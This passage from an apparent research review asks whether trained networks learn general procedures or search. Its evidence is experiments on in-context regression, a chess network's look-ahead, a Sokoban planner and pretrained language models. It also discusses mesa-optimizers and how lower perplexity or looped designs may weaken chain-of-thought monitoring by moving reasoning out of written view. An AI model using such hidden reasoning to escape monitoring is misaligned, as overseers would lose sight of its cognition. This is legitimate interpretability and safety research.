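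Suppose γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 20. After 10,000 training steps, the log odds of memorising rather than generalising are 10 − 20 = −10, and the network generalises almost perfectly. The log odds reach 0 at 40,000 steps and +10 at 90,000, by which point the network relies almost entirely on memory. Training on more tasks makes memory more complex, which raises ΔK. It usually also reduces memory's advantage, ΔL, because a long list of tasks resembles the whole family. If ΔK doubles and ΔL halves, the log odds reach 0 at 640,000 steps instead of 40,000.

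Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and a simpler version of the Markov task, in which a network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. For each setting, they fitted only α, β and γ, using networks from 11 training runs. The mixture's predictions matched the transformers' outputs very closely, including under conditions not used for fitting. Across 72 combinations of network width, prompt length and task size, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression outputs. The rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and the agreement score was 0.92 for classification. The formula's weight on memorising also correlated at 0.98 or higher with how closely the transformers resembled the memorising predictor.

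This is strong evidence that two predictors and a trade-off describe these networks well. The evidence about why is weaker, because Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that compressed file size is only a rough guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. The fits also cover only sequences from training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues did find that the resistance to complexity falls as networks get wider, which is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that a wider transformer memorised more.

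The account conflicts with earlier work on very diverse training. Raventós and colleagues report that above their threshold, more training brings a network closer to the general predictor. In the urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising them. By Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the time before memorisation takes over grows faster than the number of tasks, and becomes infinite only if memorising stops reducing the loss. Gibson and colleagues instead expect a firm limit once the network runs out of capacity. These views predict nearly the same behaviour over the usual length of training, but much longer runs could help decide between them.

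As in Park and colleagues' blend, the odds in the formula depend on the network, not the prompt. The choice between memorising and generalising happens during training, so it isn't algorithm selection at inference time. The formula also suggests that for a third strategy, such as search, to appear, it would need either a lower loss than both predictors or a similar loss with less complexity. In these experiments the general predictor is already a short formula that gives the best possible answer on new tasks, so search would have no advantage.

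### New combinations of familiar functions

The easiest test of general learning uses new tasks from a family seen in training, such as linear functions with new weights. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested 12-layer transformers with 9.5 million parameters on such tasks and also on functions from outside every training family.

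The transformers did very well on functions from the training mix. In one experiment, half the training functions were dense, using all 20 weights, and half were sparse, using only two. Given 16 examples, the transformer trained on both families predicted about as well as a specialist trained only on the relevant one. Its predictions were nearly identical to the specialist's when the function was very sparse or very dense, and lay between those of the two specialists when about four weights were non-zero. This is good evidence that the method changes with the prompt, which the Markov experiments did not show. However, a single method that adjusts smoothly to sparsity would produce the same results.

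Yadlowsky and colleagues trained another transformer on straight lines and sine waves. It could continue either one from examples. Given a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it did reasonably well only if one part dominated, in which case it treated the sum as that part alone. If both parts mattered, its predictions were erratic and did not fit even the examples in the prompt. It also failed on sine waves with frequencies far from those common in training.

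A selector should fail in this way because it can choose a line or a wave but not their sum. An averager whose prior covers only those two families should fail too. A search that could add two fitted functions would have found the rule, because the examples show that neither a line nor a wave is enough. But the training mix contained only two families and never rewarded combining them, so the experiment doesn't test whether diverse training produces search. A fairer test would train a transformer on many sums and products of functions, then test it on combinations left out of training.

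When no type of function from training fits a new task, models seem to use the best available one. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and tested it on unseen types. It performed like a system that fits a type of function from training to the examples by gradient descent. After training on several types, it tended to use the one with the lowest error on the new task, which they call low-test-error preference and support with a theoretical analysis.

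For example, suppose a model can fit lines and parabolas, and its prompt gives the cubes 1→1, 2→8, 3→27, 4→?. The best-fitting line, 13x − 14, predicts 38. The parabola 6x² − 11x + 6 goes through all three points and predicts 58. The model should choose the parabola because it fits the examples better, but the correct answer is 64. With a fourth and fifth example, the parabola would no longer fit. A model that searches could use those errors to try a cubic, but if it can only select, it has to keep whichever line or parabola fits best. The preference found by Wang, Wang and colleagues is consistent with selection, but also with averaging, where the best-fitting function gets the most weight.

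### Familiar functions with unfamiliar inputs

A standard least-squares routine works on any numbers. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether the method a transformer learns does too. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, but the training inputs all lay in a random ten-dimensional subspace. The two-dimensional equivalent is training only on points along one line through the origin. They then tested the transformer on inputs from the other ten dimensions.

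Least squares worked equally well in both subspaces, but the transformer did well in the one it had trained on and its error grew steadily as the researchers blended in the other. The results were much the same when they restricted the functions' weights instead of the inputs. The transformer's errors also didn't match those of least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input, which is evidence against the possibility that it runs least squares but can't use the unfamiliar dimensions.

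Hill and colleagues also report that, once the prompt held enough examples, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's even on familiar inputs. The outputs had no noise, so least squares recovers the weights exactly, and any approximate method looks far worse by comparison. This gap is therefore weaker evidence against general learning than the transformer's failure on new inputs, which shows that the learned procedure depends on properties of the training inputs.

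The one-step gradient method from the previous section shows how this dependence can arise. Its prediction is η times the average of yᵢ(xᵢ·x_new), and training sets η to suit the typical size of the inputs. If the function's weights double, the outputs yᵢ double, so the prediction correctly doubles. It also correctly doubles if only the query doubles. But if every input doubles, including the query, the prediction becomes eight times as large when it should only double. The network cannot correct η from the prompt because η is part of its weights.

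*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) finds the same division in theory. The trained transformer tolerates changes in the task and the query, but not in the distribution of the prompt's inputs. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) finds similar failures in experiments with nonlinear functions. Its transformers do well on data like their training data, but fail when the outputs are on a different scale or the inputs cover a wider range. The paper attributes this to the architecture rather than the difficulty of the problem, since classical methods handle the same changes exactly.

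Hill and colleagues' results are compatible with the evidence that some networks reduce an error on the prompt's data step by step, but they limit what we can conclude from it. A procedure can act as an optimizer on familiar inputs and stop working on others. If a search scored its candidates on the prompt's examples, poor scores would at least indicate that something was wrong.

### The widest generalisation

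Some networks generalise well beyond their training tasks. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reports that transformers could still learn linear functions when the prompts differed from the training data, or when the query and the examples came from different distributions. Hill and colleagues suggest that the transformers succeeded because the data changed within the prompt, which is easier to handle than a difference between training and testing.

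*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It treats each linear function's weights as a direction and trains transformers only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, where 180° covers every direction. Once the training angle passed a critical value below 180°, the transformers did as well on all directions as those trained on the whole range. If they had memorised their tasks, they should have used the nearest training direction for each new one.

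This seems to contradict Hill and colleagues, who found that transformers failed on unfamiliar weights, but the two studies left different gaps in the training data. Weights within a set angle of a fixed direction vary in every dimension, so the transformer has to learn to use all the dimensions, while weights from a ten-dimensional subspace leave out the other ten completely. Diverse training may therefore need to cover every basic component of a task but not every combination of components. For linear functions, one fixed procedure can handle the new combinations, so the result shows general learning but doesn't establish that the transformer searches over algorithms.

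Kirsch and colleagues tested a larger change. They trained transformers only on scrambled MNIST digits, then prompted them with images from other collections. Each prompt had 99 labelled examples, and random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. For comparison, they trained a classifier on each task by gradient descent, using the same 99 examples.

| Images | Transformer | Gradient descent |
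|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 74% | 70% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 62% | 51% |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53% | 38% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19% | 15% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15% | 10% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% |

The transformer could not have scored 62% on clothing images by remembering digit tasks, so it must have learned a procedure that applies to images in general. That procedure could still be a form of lookup that copies the labels of similar examples in the prompt. Mixing pixels with a random linear map roughly preserves which images are similar, so copying would work on any scrambled task and on new kinds of image. It would also be enough for the perfect score on random noise, because that test used only ten different images and the last one had almost certainly appeared earlier in the prompt.

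Two other results fit this reading. The amount of information a network could carry forward from its prompt predicted its performance better than its number of weights did. This would be expected if the network has to keep the examples for comparison, though any learner has to keep some information. When Kirsch and colleagues replaced the raw pixels with features from a network pretrained on photographs, a transformer trained on MNIST reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Much of its difficulty with photographs had come from using raw pixels, which often differ greatly between similar objects.

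## Has search been found inside trained networks?

For most of the tasks in these experiments, a fixed procedure such as ridge regression or copying labels is enough, so training put little pressure on the networks to learn search. Networks trained on games and puzzles are more likely to learn it. Whether a chess move is good depends on the possible replies, and nobody has a formula for finding good moves. Researchers also know what to look for, since programmers have for decades written game-playing software that searches through moves.

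### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, switched off the tree search and studied the network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. It learned from the results of tree searches that an earlier version of the engine had run. Even without its own tree search, it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. (One of Hubinger's coauthors had suspected that AlphaZero's network, which is similar in purpose, does some searching of its own.)

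Jenner and colleagues wanted test puzzles in which the first move only makes sense to a player who has seen the third. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. To find such puzzles, they started with 900,000 from Lichess and discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that the full network got wrong, which left 22,500.

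For each puzzle, they then changed one detail of the position, choosing a change that strongly affected the full network but barely affected the weaker one. They ran the full network on the original position and replaced its activations on a single square with those from the altered position. In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) was unusually important. Replacing its activations in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from that square, the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive square in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

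They also found an attention head in the twelfth layer that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Zeroing the one attention weight that links those squares lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the lines along which a knight, bishop or rook can move, and seem to compute what the piece would do after it arrives. A probe could predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights.

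This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. It is not yet evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle and say they did not test whether the network compares lines. Their puzzles are also unusually hard, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move.

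Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also presents evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, though how far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. These sequences are the candidates a search would choose among. To show that the network also scores them and chooses by the scores, an experiment would need to raise the network's score for a losing line and make the network switch to it.

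Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, whose solutions the network loses, to check whether look-ahead breaks down on them. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead, which still seems to occur on these puzzles.

### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a family of recurrent networks, called DRC, that play it very well. The version that later researchers analyzed has three layers and runs them three times before each move, for nine layers of sequential computation. It also keeps its memory from one move to the next.

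The network was trained for two billion moves on 900,000 levels. It received a reward for each box on a target, a larger one for finishing a level and a small penalty for every step. Its training included no tree search to imitate and no example plans, so any planning had to be learned from playing the game.

This network's solve rate rose by 4.7% when it had extra time to compute, receiving the opening position ten times before making a move, which amounts to about 90 layers of computation. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network also gains computing time by sometimes walking in circles at the start of a level. Its internal plan gets longer and better as it does so, and training rewards this behavior. The plan predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance.

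A second paper, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how the network stores its plan. Its memory consists of 96 grids, each laid over the board. In 59 of them, most of which stand for a direction, a high value on a square means that a box or the player will move from there in that direction. Erasing what these 59 grids carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 58%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 11%. (The difference isn't just the number of grids, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 cut it by 41%.)

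The plan also controls the moves. Across 10,000 moves, the researchers edited grids to change the player's next move. This succeeded 86% of the time with the grids for box movement but only 53% of the time with those for the player's own movement, mainly because the latter have no influence while the player is pushing a box.

### How the network abandons a route

One level, on a 20×20 board, shows how a plan forms and how the network gives one up.

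1. The network starts one path at the box and another at the target, and extends both a square at a time. The second path runs backwards: where it climbs up from the target, the box will later come down.
2. At a junction, the path from the target can go straight on or turn. The weights that extend a path in a straight line are larger than those that turn it, so going straight gets the higher activation and suppresses the turn.
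3. Going straight leads to a wall. The path bends round and soon runs into another wall.
4. The second wall produces negative activation. The weights that extended the path now carry this negative value back along it towards the junction.
5. With the straight route weakened, the turn is no longer suppressed. The path grows in the new direction until it meets the one coming from the box, and the network has a complete route.

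To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the second wall to be positive. The network did not back up, and instead tried to join the two paths through the wall. They repeated the intervention on similar retreats in 512 levels. In the grids that hold long-term plans, it stopped the network from abandoning the path in 85% of cases. The figure was 49% in the grids for the next few moves, where negative values also have other uses.

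This network meets all three parts of the definition. It builds its routes during the game, each route has a strength that depends on the walls and targets it meets, and the network drops a route when that strength falls. It chooses between complete routes in much the same way. If two are equally good, the one with the slightly higher activation suppresses the other within a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the directions compete, both routes stayed active.

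However, the network doesn't seem to score routes by their length, even though it usually takes the shorter of two, as the penalty on steps would encourage. In one experiment, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network finished both and chose the longer one, which had the higher activation. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network normally chooses shorter routes because it completes them sooner.

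Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that there are mesa-optimizers that pursue goals through actions. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as having an explicitly represented objective, and this network's objective is only partly explicit, since its preference for short routes comes from how fast paths grow. But the network generates plans, tests them against the level and discards the bad ones, so the disagreement is about whether to call it a mesa-optimizer. The description also doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small and apparently irrelevant change to an obstacle can change the route. Most of the analysis covers a single network, although four others from separate training runs had the same main parts.

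The result is consistent with the argument that a general maze-solver takes less space than a list of turns, since this network had to handle 900,000 levels. It also bears on whether gradient descent can find a search at all. The competition between directions appeared after 19 million moves, less than 1% of the training. The architecture probably made this easier, because it applies the same small set of weights to every square and its neighbours, and extending a path only requires looking at neighbours. A path of a few squares is presumably useful on easy levels too, so the search could start small and grow.

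The network's search procedure was general, but training fitted its settings to 10×10 boards, much as the learning rate in the regression networks suited inputs of a familiar size. On boards larger than about 15×15, the network failed at zigzag levels because the activation faded before the paths could meet. Strengthening the weights that maintain the plan by 20% let it solve such levels on boards up to 25×25.

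### Transformers on graphs

Finding a route through a graph, a set of linked points, is a clear example of a search problem. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues found an interpretable method for it in a small transformer trained on paths in trees. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trains small transformers on graphs in general to work out which points connect. The transformers learned to do this when given the right mix of training examples.

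Unlike the Sokoban network, the transformers learned to keep, for every point at once, a set of the points that can be reached from it. Each layer enlarges these sets. If the links run A→B→C→D→E, then after one layer each point's set contains the next point. If each later layer merges a point's set with the sets of the points already in it, A's set includes C after two layers and E after three. The distance covered doubles with each layer, so the number of points that a transformer can cover grows exponentially with its number of layers.

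On larger graphs, the transformers still had trouble learning this. Neither adding parameters nor letting the model write out its search solved the problem. Ten layers of doubling would be enough for a path of several hundred steps if training produced the right weights.

The method also barely counts as search, at least by the three-part definition. It explores the graph, but every set keeps growing regardless of the question, and the method never scores one route against another or abandons a bad one.

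### From routes to procedures

Even the Sokoban network searches only over actions. Its candidates are routes for boxes, and it plans them all with the same method. The chess network looks ahead through moves, and the graph transformers enlarge sets of points. To search over algorithms, a network would have to represent whole procedures and score them, and none of these experiments found one that does. They weren't designed to, since playing Sokoban never requires inventing a new way of planning.

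Such a result would probably resemble the Sokoban one, with candidate rules in place of routes. In the earlier prompt 1→2, 2→12, 3→6, 4→14, the rule doubles odd numbers and adds ten to even ones. The activations would have to hold a candidate such as "double everything", together with the 4 that it gives for the second example. The mismatch between 4 and 12 would weaken the candidate until another one replaced it, as a wall does to a route. Researchers could then suppress the mismatch, as in the Sokoban experiment, and see whether the answer for an input of 6 changed from 16 to 12, as doubling would give.

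Searching over plans may be more like searching over algorithms than it looks, because a list of moves is already a simple program without loops or conditions. If the available actions were "double", "add ten" and "check whether the number is even", a planner that put them in sequence would be writing procedures. A network that can plan routes might learn to do this too.

But Sokoban makes search unusually easy. The network can store each part of a plan at the board square it concerns, and can reject a path at the square where it meets a wall. Procedures such as "double" and "add ten" have no obvious spatial arrangement like this. The only general way to find out that a candidate procedure fails is to run it on the examples, which uses up layers. How much of this testing a language model can do depends on how much it can compute before it writes anything.

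### How much models can do without writing

The Sokoban network plans with nine layers of computation per move and benefits further from about 90. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the layer count of a large language model does not by itself rule out a short search within one forward pass. However, the Sokoban network reuses the same three layers, while each layer in a transformer has its own weights.

One way to measure what language models do in that space is to make them answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* describes such a test on fairly easy competition mathematics. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the problems when it answered immediately, and 51% when meaningless text, such as a count from one upwards, came before the answer. Models from before 2024 gained nothing from such filler.

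Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. It adds no layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps stays the same, and it can't carry written reasoning, because the model doesn't choose the text. The gain suggests that recent models have learned to use the extra positions, perhaps to work on several parts of a problem at once. A search could use them to try several candidates at once, but so could a selector with a fixed menu, so the test can't distinguish the two.

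The ability also improves as pretraining improves. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which converts a model's average loss on new text into a number of options:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{\,\text{average loss in bits per token}}.$$

A loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal figures and argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without written steps, and that some architecture changes also help. They therefore expect written reasoning to become a less reliable way of monitoring models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity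 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers more evidence of the same link and describes the correlation as strong.

According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said that the depth of computation in current frontier models is still within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, a good part of the improvement must come from doing more in each layer rather than from added depth. A model that has learned to recognise a whole step of algebra at once needs fewer layers than one that works through its parts.

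This weakens one version of the argument from limited depth. The theorems about long chains of dependent steps still hold, but they don't establish which practical problems need such chains, because a step that takes five layers in one model may take one in another. So when a model fails at a task without writing out its reasoning, as Gao and Gao's small models did with a rule about the third letter of a word, that is poor evidence about what a better-trained model of similar depth would do.

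Lower perplexity means that a model predicts text better, which could come from more stored facts, better heuristics or a wider choice of procedures, all of which reduce the number of layers needed. It therefore doesn't show that the better models search. The argument from depth still partly applies to search, because a model can't use one candidate's failure to build another until the first has failed.

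Looped transformers could change this. Like the Sokoban network, they pass activations through the same layers several times before producing an output, so the same weights can be used to repeatedly try, check and revise possible solutions. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, discusses reports that Astra has this design and rumours that the design hides its reasoning, but doubts that the two are connected. Astra's written reasoning may be shorter simply because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes that need correcting.

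Outsiders cannot easily settle such questions without knowing the model's architecture. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much step-by-step computation a model could do without putting it into words, adapting an idea from Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The measure would cap how many revisions a hidden search could make. Testing whether a model actually revises procedures within that limit would still take an intervention like the one at the Sokoban wall.

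## Do pretrained language models behave like the small models?

Most of the evidence for learned algorithms comes from small transformers trained only on the problem they were later tested on. A language model trains on text, where lists of input-output pairs are rare, and it could predict most text well without fitting a function.

For the small-model results to apply to pretrained language models, training on text would have to produce similar procedures as a by-product. These procedures would also have to work on tokens, since a language model receives −209 as a few characters rather than as the quantity a regression network receives. And when a prompt contains a learning problem, the model would have to use such a procedure instead of recalling something it already knows.

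### Gradient descent in language models

Damai Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that language models do perform gradient descent when they process examples. Their argument starts from algebra. Without softmax, an attention head's output for a query q is

$$\text{output}\approx\Big(W_0+\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)q,$$

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of each token in the examples, and W₀ collects what the head would do without them. The sum has the same form as the gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, with the values in place of the prediction errors. Damai Dai and colleagues therefore treat the values as gradients and describe in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning (fine-tuning means further training on a specific task). But the construction's weights make the values equal the errors, while in a language model the formula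 holds whatever the values contain.

They also compared prompting with fine-tuning in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, using six classification datasets. Each model either had up to 32 examples in its prompt or trained on the same examples for one pass. When fine-tuning corrected a mistake the model made without examples, prompting also corrected it in 86% of cases for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. The two methods also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, where 1 means the same direction and random changes scored about 0.

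The 86% is less impressive than it looks. Averaged over the six datasets, the smaller model was right 55% of the time without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with examples in the prompt. Any method that is right 76% of the time, however it works, will correct many of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrects.

The similarity scores have a more serious problem. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on networks with random weights, which cannot learn from a prompt at all. On four of five datasets, the untrained network's attention outputs scored at least as high as the trained one's. The original measure also rescaled the vectors before subtracting the no-example output from each, which leaves a shared component in both differences. Two unrelated random changes can then score 0.25. Without the rescaling, the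 average for the smaller GPT model fell from 0.19 to 0.10. (On a measure of changes in attention patterns, the trained network did beat the untrained one on three of the five datasets.)

Deutch and colleagues also point out that information flows differently in fine-tuning and in a forward pass. Fine-tuning changes an early layer according to an error measured at the last layer, but in a forward pass the early layer has finished before the last one starts. They designed a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer using only a prediction read from that layer, and the similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low. The difference in information flow counts against the idea that a prompt fine-tunes the language model itself, but not against the idea that the model fits something much smaller inside its layers, such as a line.

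Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, dispute both versions. They argue that experiments on regression networks support the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent, but not the claim that training on text leads to such weights. They also note that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, which has seven billion weights, the constructed key and query matrices would need more than 99.99% of their entries to be zero, while the real matrices are far denser. The sparsity objection is weak because a network could carry out the same computation in rotated coordinates, where few entries are zero.

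Shen and colleagues' argument from the order of the examples is better. Ordinary gradient descent averages the error over all examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and its predictions varied considerably, more than those of models fine-tuned with two versions of gradient descent that do depend on order.

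They then compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same examples. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data than prompting. On news topics, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. To test for a smaller inner model, they fine-tuned only the value weights of one middle or one late layer, and again found a gap between fine-tuning and prompting. But there are far too many subsets of weights to test every one, and they conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

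A newer result looks like a revival of the original claim. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is exactly equal to a change in the block's feed-forward weights. Let a be the attention output without the examples and a′ the output with them. Adding

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

to the first weight matrix W makes the block respond to a as it would have responded to a′. With single numbers, if W = 2 and the examples raise the attention output from 1 to 1.5, then ΔW = 1, and the new weight of 3 times the old input of 1 equals the old weight of 2 times the new input of 1.5. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result and tests it on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

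The implied weights change a little as each token arrives, and Dherin and colleagues show that these changes can be written as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this follows from algebra, since any sequence of changes is gradient descent on some suitably chosen loss. The result holds for any prompt and even for untrained weights, so it can't show that a model has learned to reduce the error on its examples. That would require the loss to be meaningful, which they prove only for linear attention with particular weights.

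Behavioural comparisons also show differences between fine-tuning and in-context learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, up to 1,024 strings from an artificial grammar, either as training data or in the prompt. They tested whether each model then gave grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a few errors. A model assigned similar probabilities under the two methods when it had partly learned the grammar, but the probabilities diverged as it got better. In-context learning also depended on which tokens the grammar used, while fine-tuning hardly did.

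There is now little evidence that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. It is still unclear whether some layers improve a small internal fit step by step, as in the regression networks. Settling this would require evidence from inside a pretrained model.

### Predicting a hidden Markov model

The most detailed study of this kind is *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Yijia Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Like Xie and colleagues, they used sequences from hidden Markov models, whose symbols depend on an unseen state. For example, someone draws balls from one of two urns, puts each ball back, and uses the same urn for the next draw 90% of the time. The left urn is 80% red and the right one is 80% blue. After red, red, blue, a predictor that uses only the last ball gives red a 36% chance. The best predictor also uses the two earlier reds, which suggest the left urn, and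 gives red a 53% chance.

The language models had to work out such probabilities from the sequence alone, with no instructions or fine-tuning. Yijia Dai and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. They always used four hidden states. Their 75 settings combined five levels of randomness in how the state changes, five in how it produces symbols, and alphabets of two, four or eight symbols. For each setting they generated 4,096 sequences and measured the models' predictions after 4 to 4,096 symbols.

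As the sequences grew, most models approached the predictions of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The Qwen models did so most consistently. The OLMo models got worse on long sequences, and Llama-3.1-8B declined sharply at 4,096 symbols. (Most models also failed to continue a string of identical symbols, and the researchers left that setting out of the later analysis.)

They compared these predictions with four kinds of algorithm:

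- A linear n-gram method looks at the last n symbols, gives each one a weight for every possible next symbol, and adds up the weights. It fits the weights to the sequence so far.
- A non-linear n-gram method treats every combination of the last n symbols separately. With four symbols and n = 4, it has 256 combinations to learn about, while the linear method has 16 inputs.
- A spectral method counts single symbols, pairs and triples, and uses matrix algebra to turn the counts into a rule for updating a belief about the hidden state.
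- Baum–Welch guesses the probabilities of the hidden process, works out which states probably produced each symbol, re-estimates the probabilities from that, and repeats until the estimates settle.

No method matched the models in every setting at every length. Both n-gram methods improved gradually, as the models did, but a linear version trained by gradient descent on squared error never caught up with them. The accuracy of the spectral methods tended to fall before it rose, because counts of triples are unreliable in short sequences.

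Yijia Dai and colleagues rule out Baum–Welch because it was accurate after very few symbols and then stayed level, whereas the models needed much longer sequences. Of the four methods, Baum–Welch is the closest to a search because it repeatedly revises an explicit hypothesis about the hidden process, although it revises only numbers, as line-fitting does. But the researchers gave it an advantage by telling it the number of hidden states. A model that had to infer that number, or could fit only a few rounds of revision into its layers, would also start more slowly. Their evidence is therefore stronger against standard Baum–Welch than against repeated revision in general.

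### Information that the model does not use

Yijia Dai and colleagues recorded the activations in each of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers. In each layer, they found the few directions in which the activations varied most, usually eight out of 2,048, and trained linear probes to read quantities from them, such as the ideal predictor's belief about the hidden state or an n-gram method's prediction.

They then tested whether the model used the information the probe had detected. They took 1,024 pairs of sequences for which an algorithm gave different estimates, and changed the activations for one sequence to match the other. From broadest to narrowest, the three interventions replaced the whole vector at the last position, replaced only its components along the eight directions, and made the smallest change that would alter the probe's output. If the model's most likely next symbol switched to the one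 implied by the other sequence, the information had affected the answer.

The main comparison was between two settings. In the first, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many symbols, as with the urns above. In the second, the state changes quickly but the latest symbol almost reveals it, so a bigram predictor, which uses only that symbol, is nearly optimal.

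The probe could read the bigram prediction in both settings. Changing that prediction had almost no effect on the model's answer in the slow, noisy setting, but in the fast, clear setting it steered the answer nearly as well as changing the ideal belief did. Changing the linear n-gram prediction, which uses a window of four symbols, had a strong effect in both settings. In the slow setting, this effect was clearly stronger than that of changing the bigram or spectral predictions, and the model's own predictions matched those of the linear n-gram method after 64 symbols.

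In the slow setting, the probe could read the ideal belief accurately from the first three layers, but even replacing the whole vector there did not change the answer. This may be because later layers can gather the evidence again from earlier positions. In the noisier settings, replacing the activations at the preceding four to six positions, but not the current one, was often enough to change the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was readable, but replacing the whole vector failed in every layer tested. This model also predicted poorly.

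Yijia Dai and colleagues conclude that language models don't carry out optimal iterative inference, but learn approximations that use a limited window and resemble gradient descent. The evidence for the window is good, but the evidence for gradient descent is weaker, because the n-gram weights in these probes came from ridge regression, which can be solved exactly without gradient descent. The interventions also changed the n-gram method's prediction for the next symbol, which is close to the model's own answer. A successful change in a late layer therefore shows that the model was about to give a similar answer, but not how it got there. The researchers could also read the fitted weights from the activations, but they did not report changing those weights to see whether the answer changed too.

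### Learning functions from written numbers

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, studied a task closer to the regression experiments. They generated functions from Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance, and so how smooth or jagged the functions are. They used four kernels and functions of one to four input variables, with 200 functions for each combination. In the main experiments, they tested Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights on prompts with up to 49 noisy examples.

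The models' errors fell with more examples and generally approached those of Gaussian process regression, the best method when the kernel is known. The two larger models did better than the smallest and did not differ significantly from each other. All three had errors well below those expected from copying the output of the nearest example. Akata and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do more than recall earlier items.

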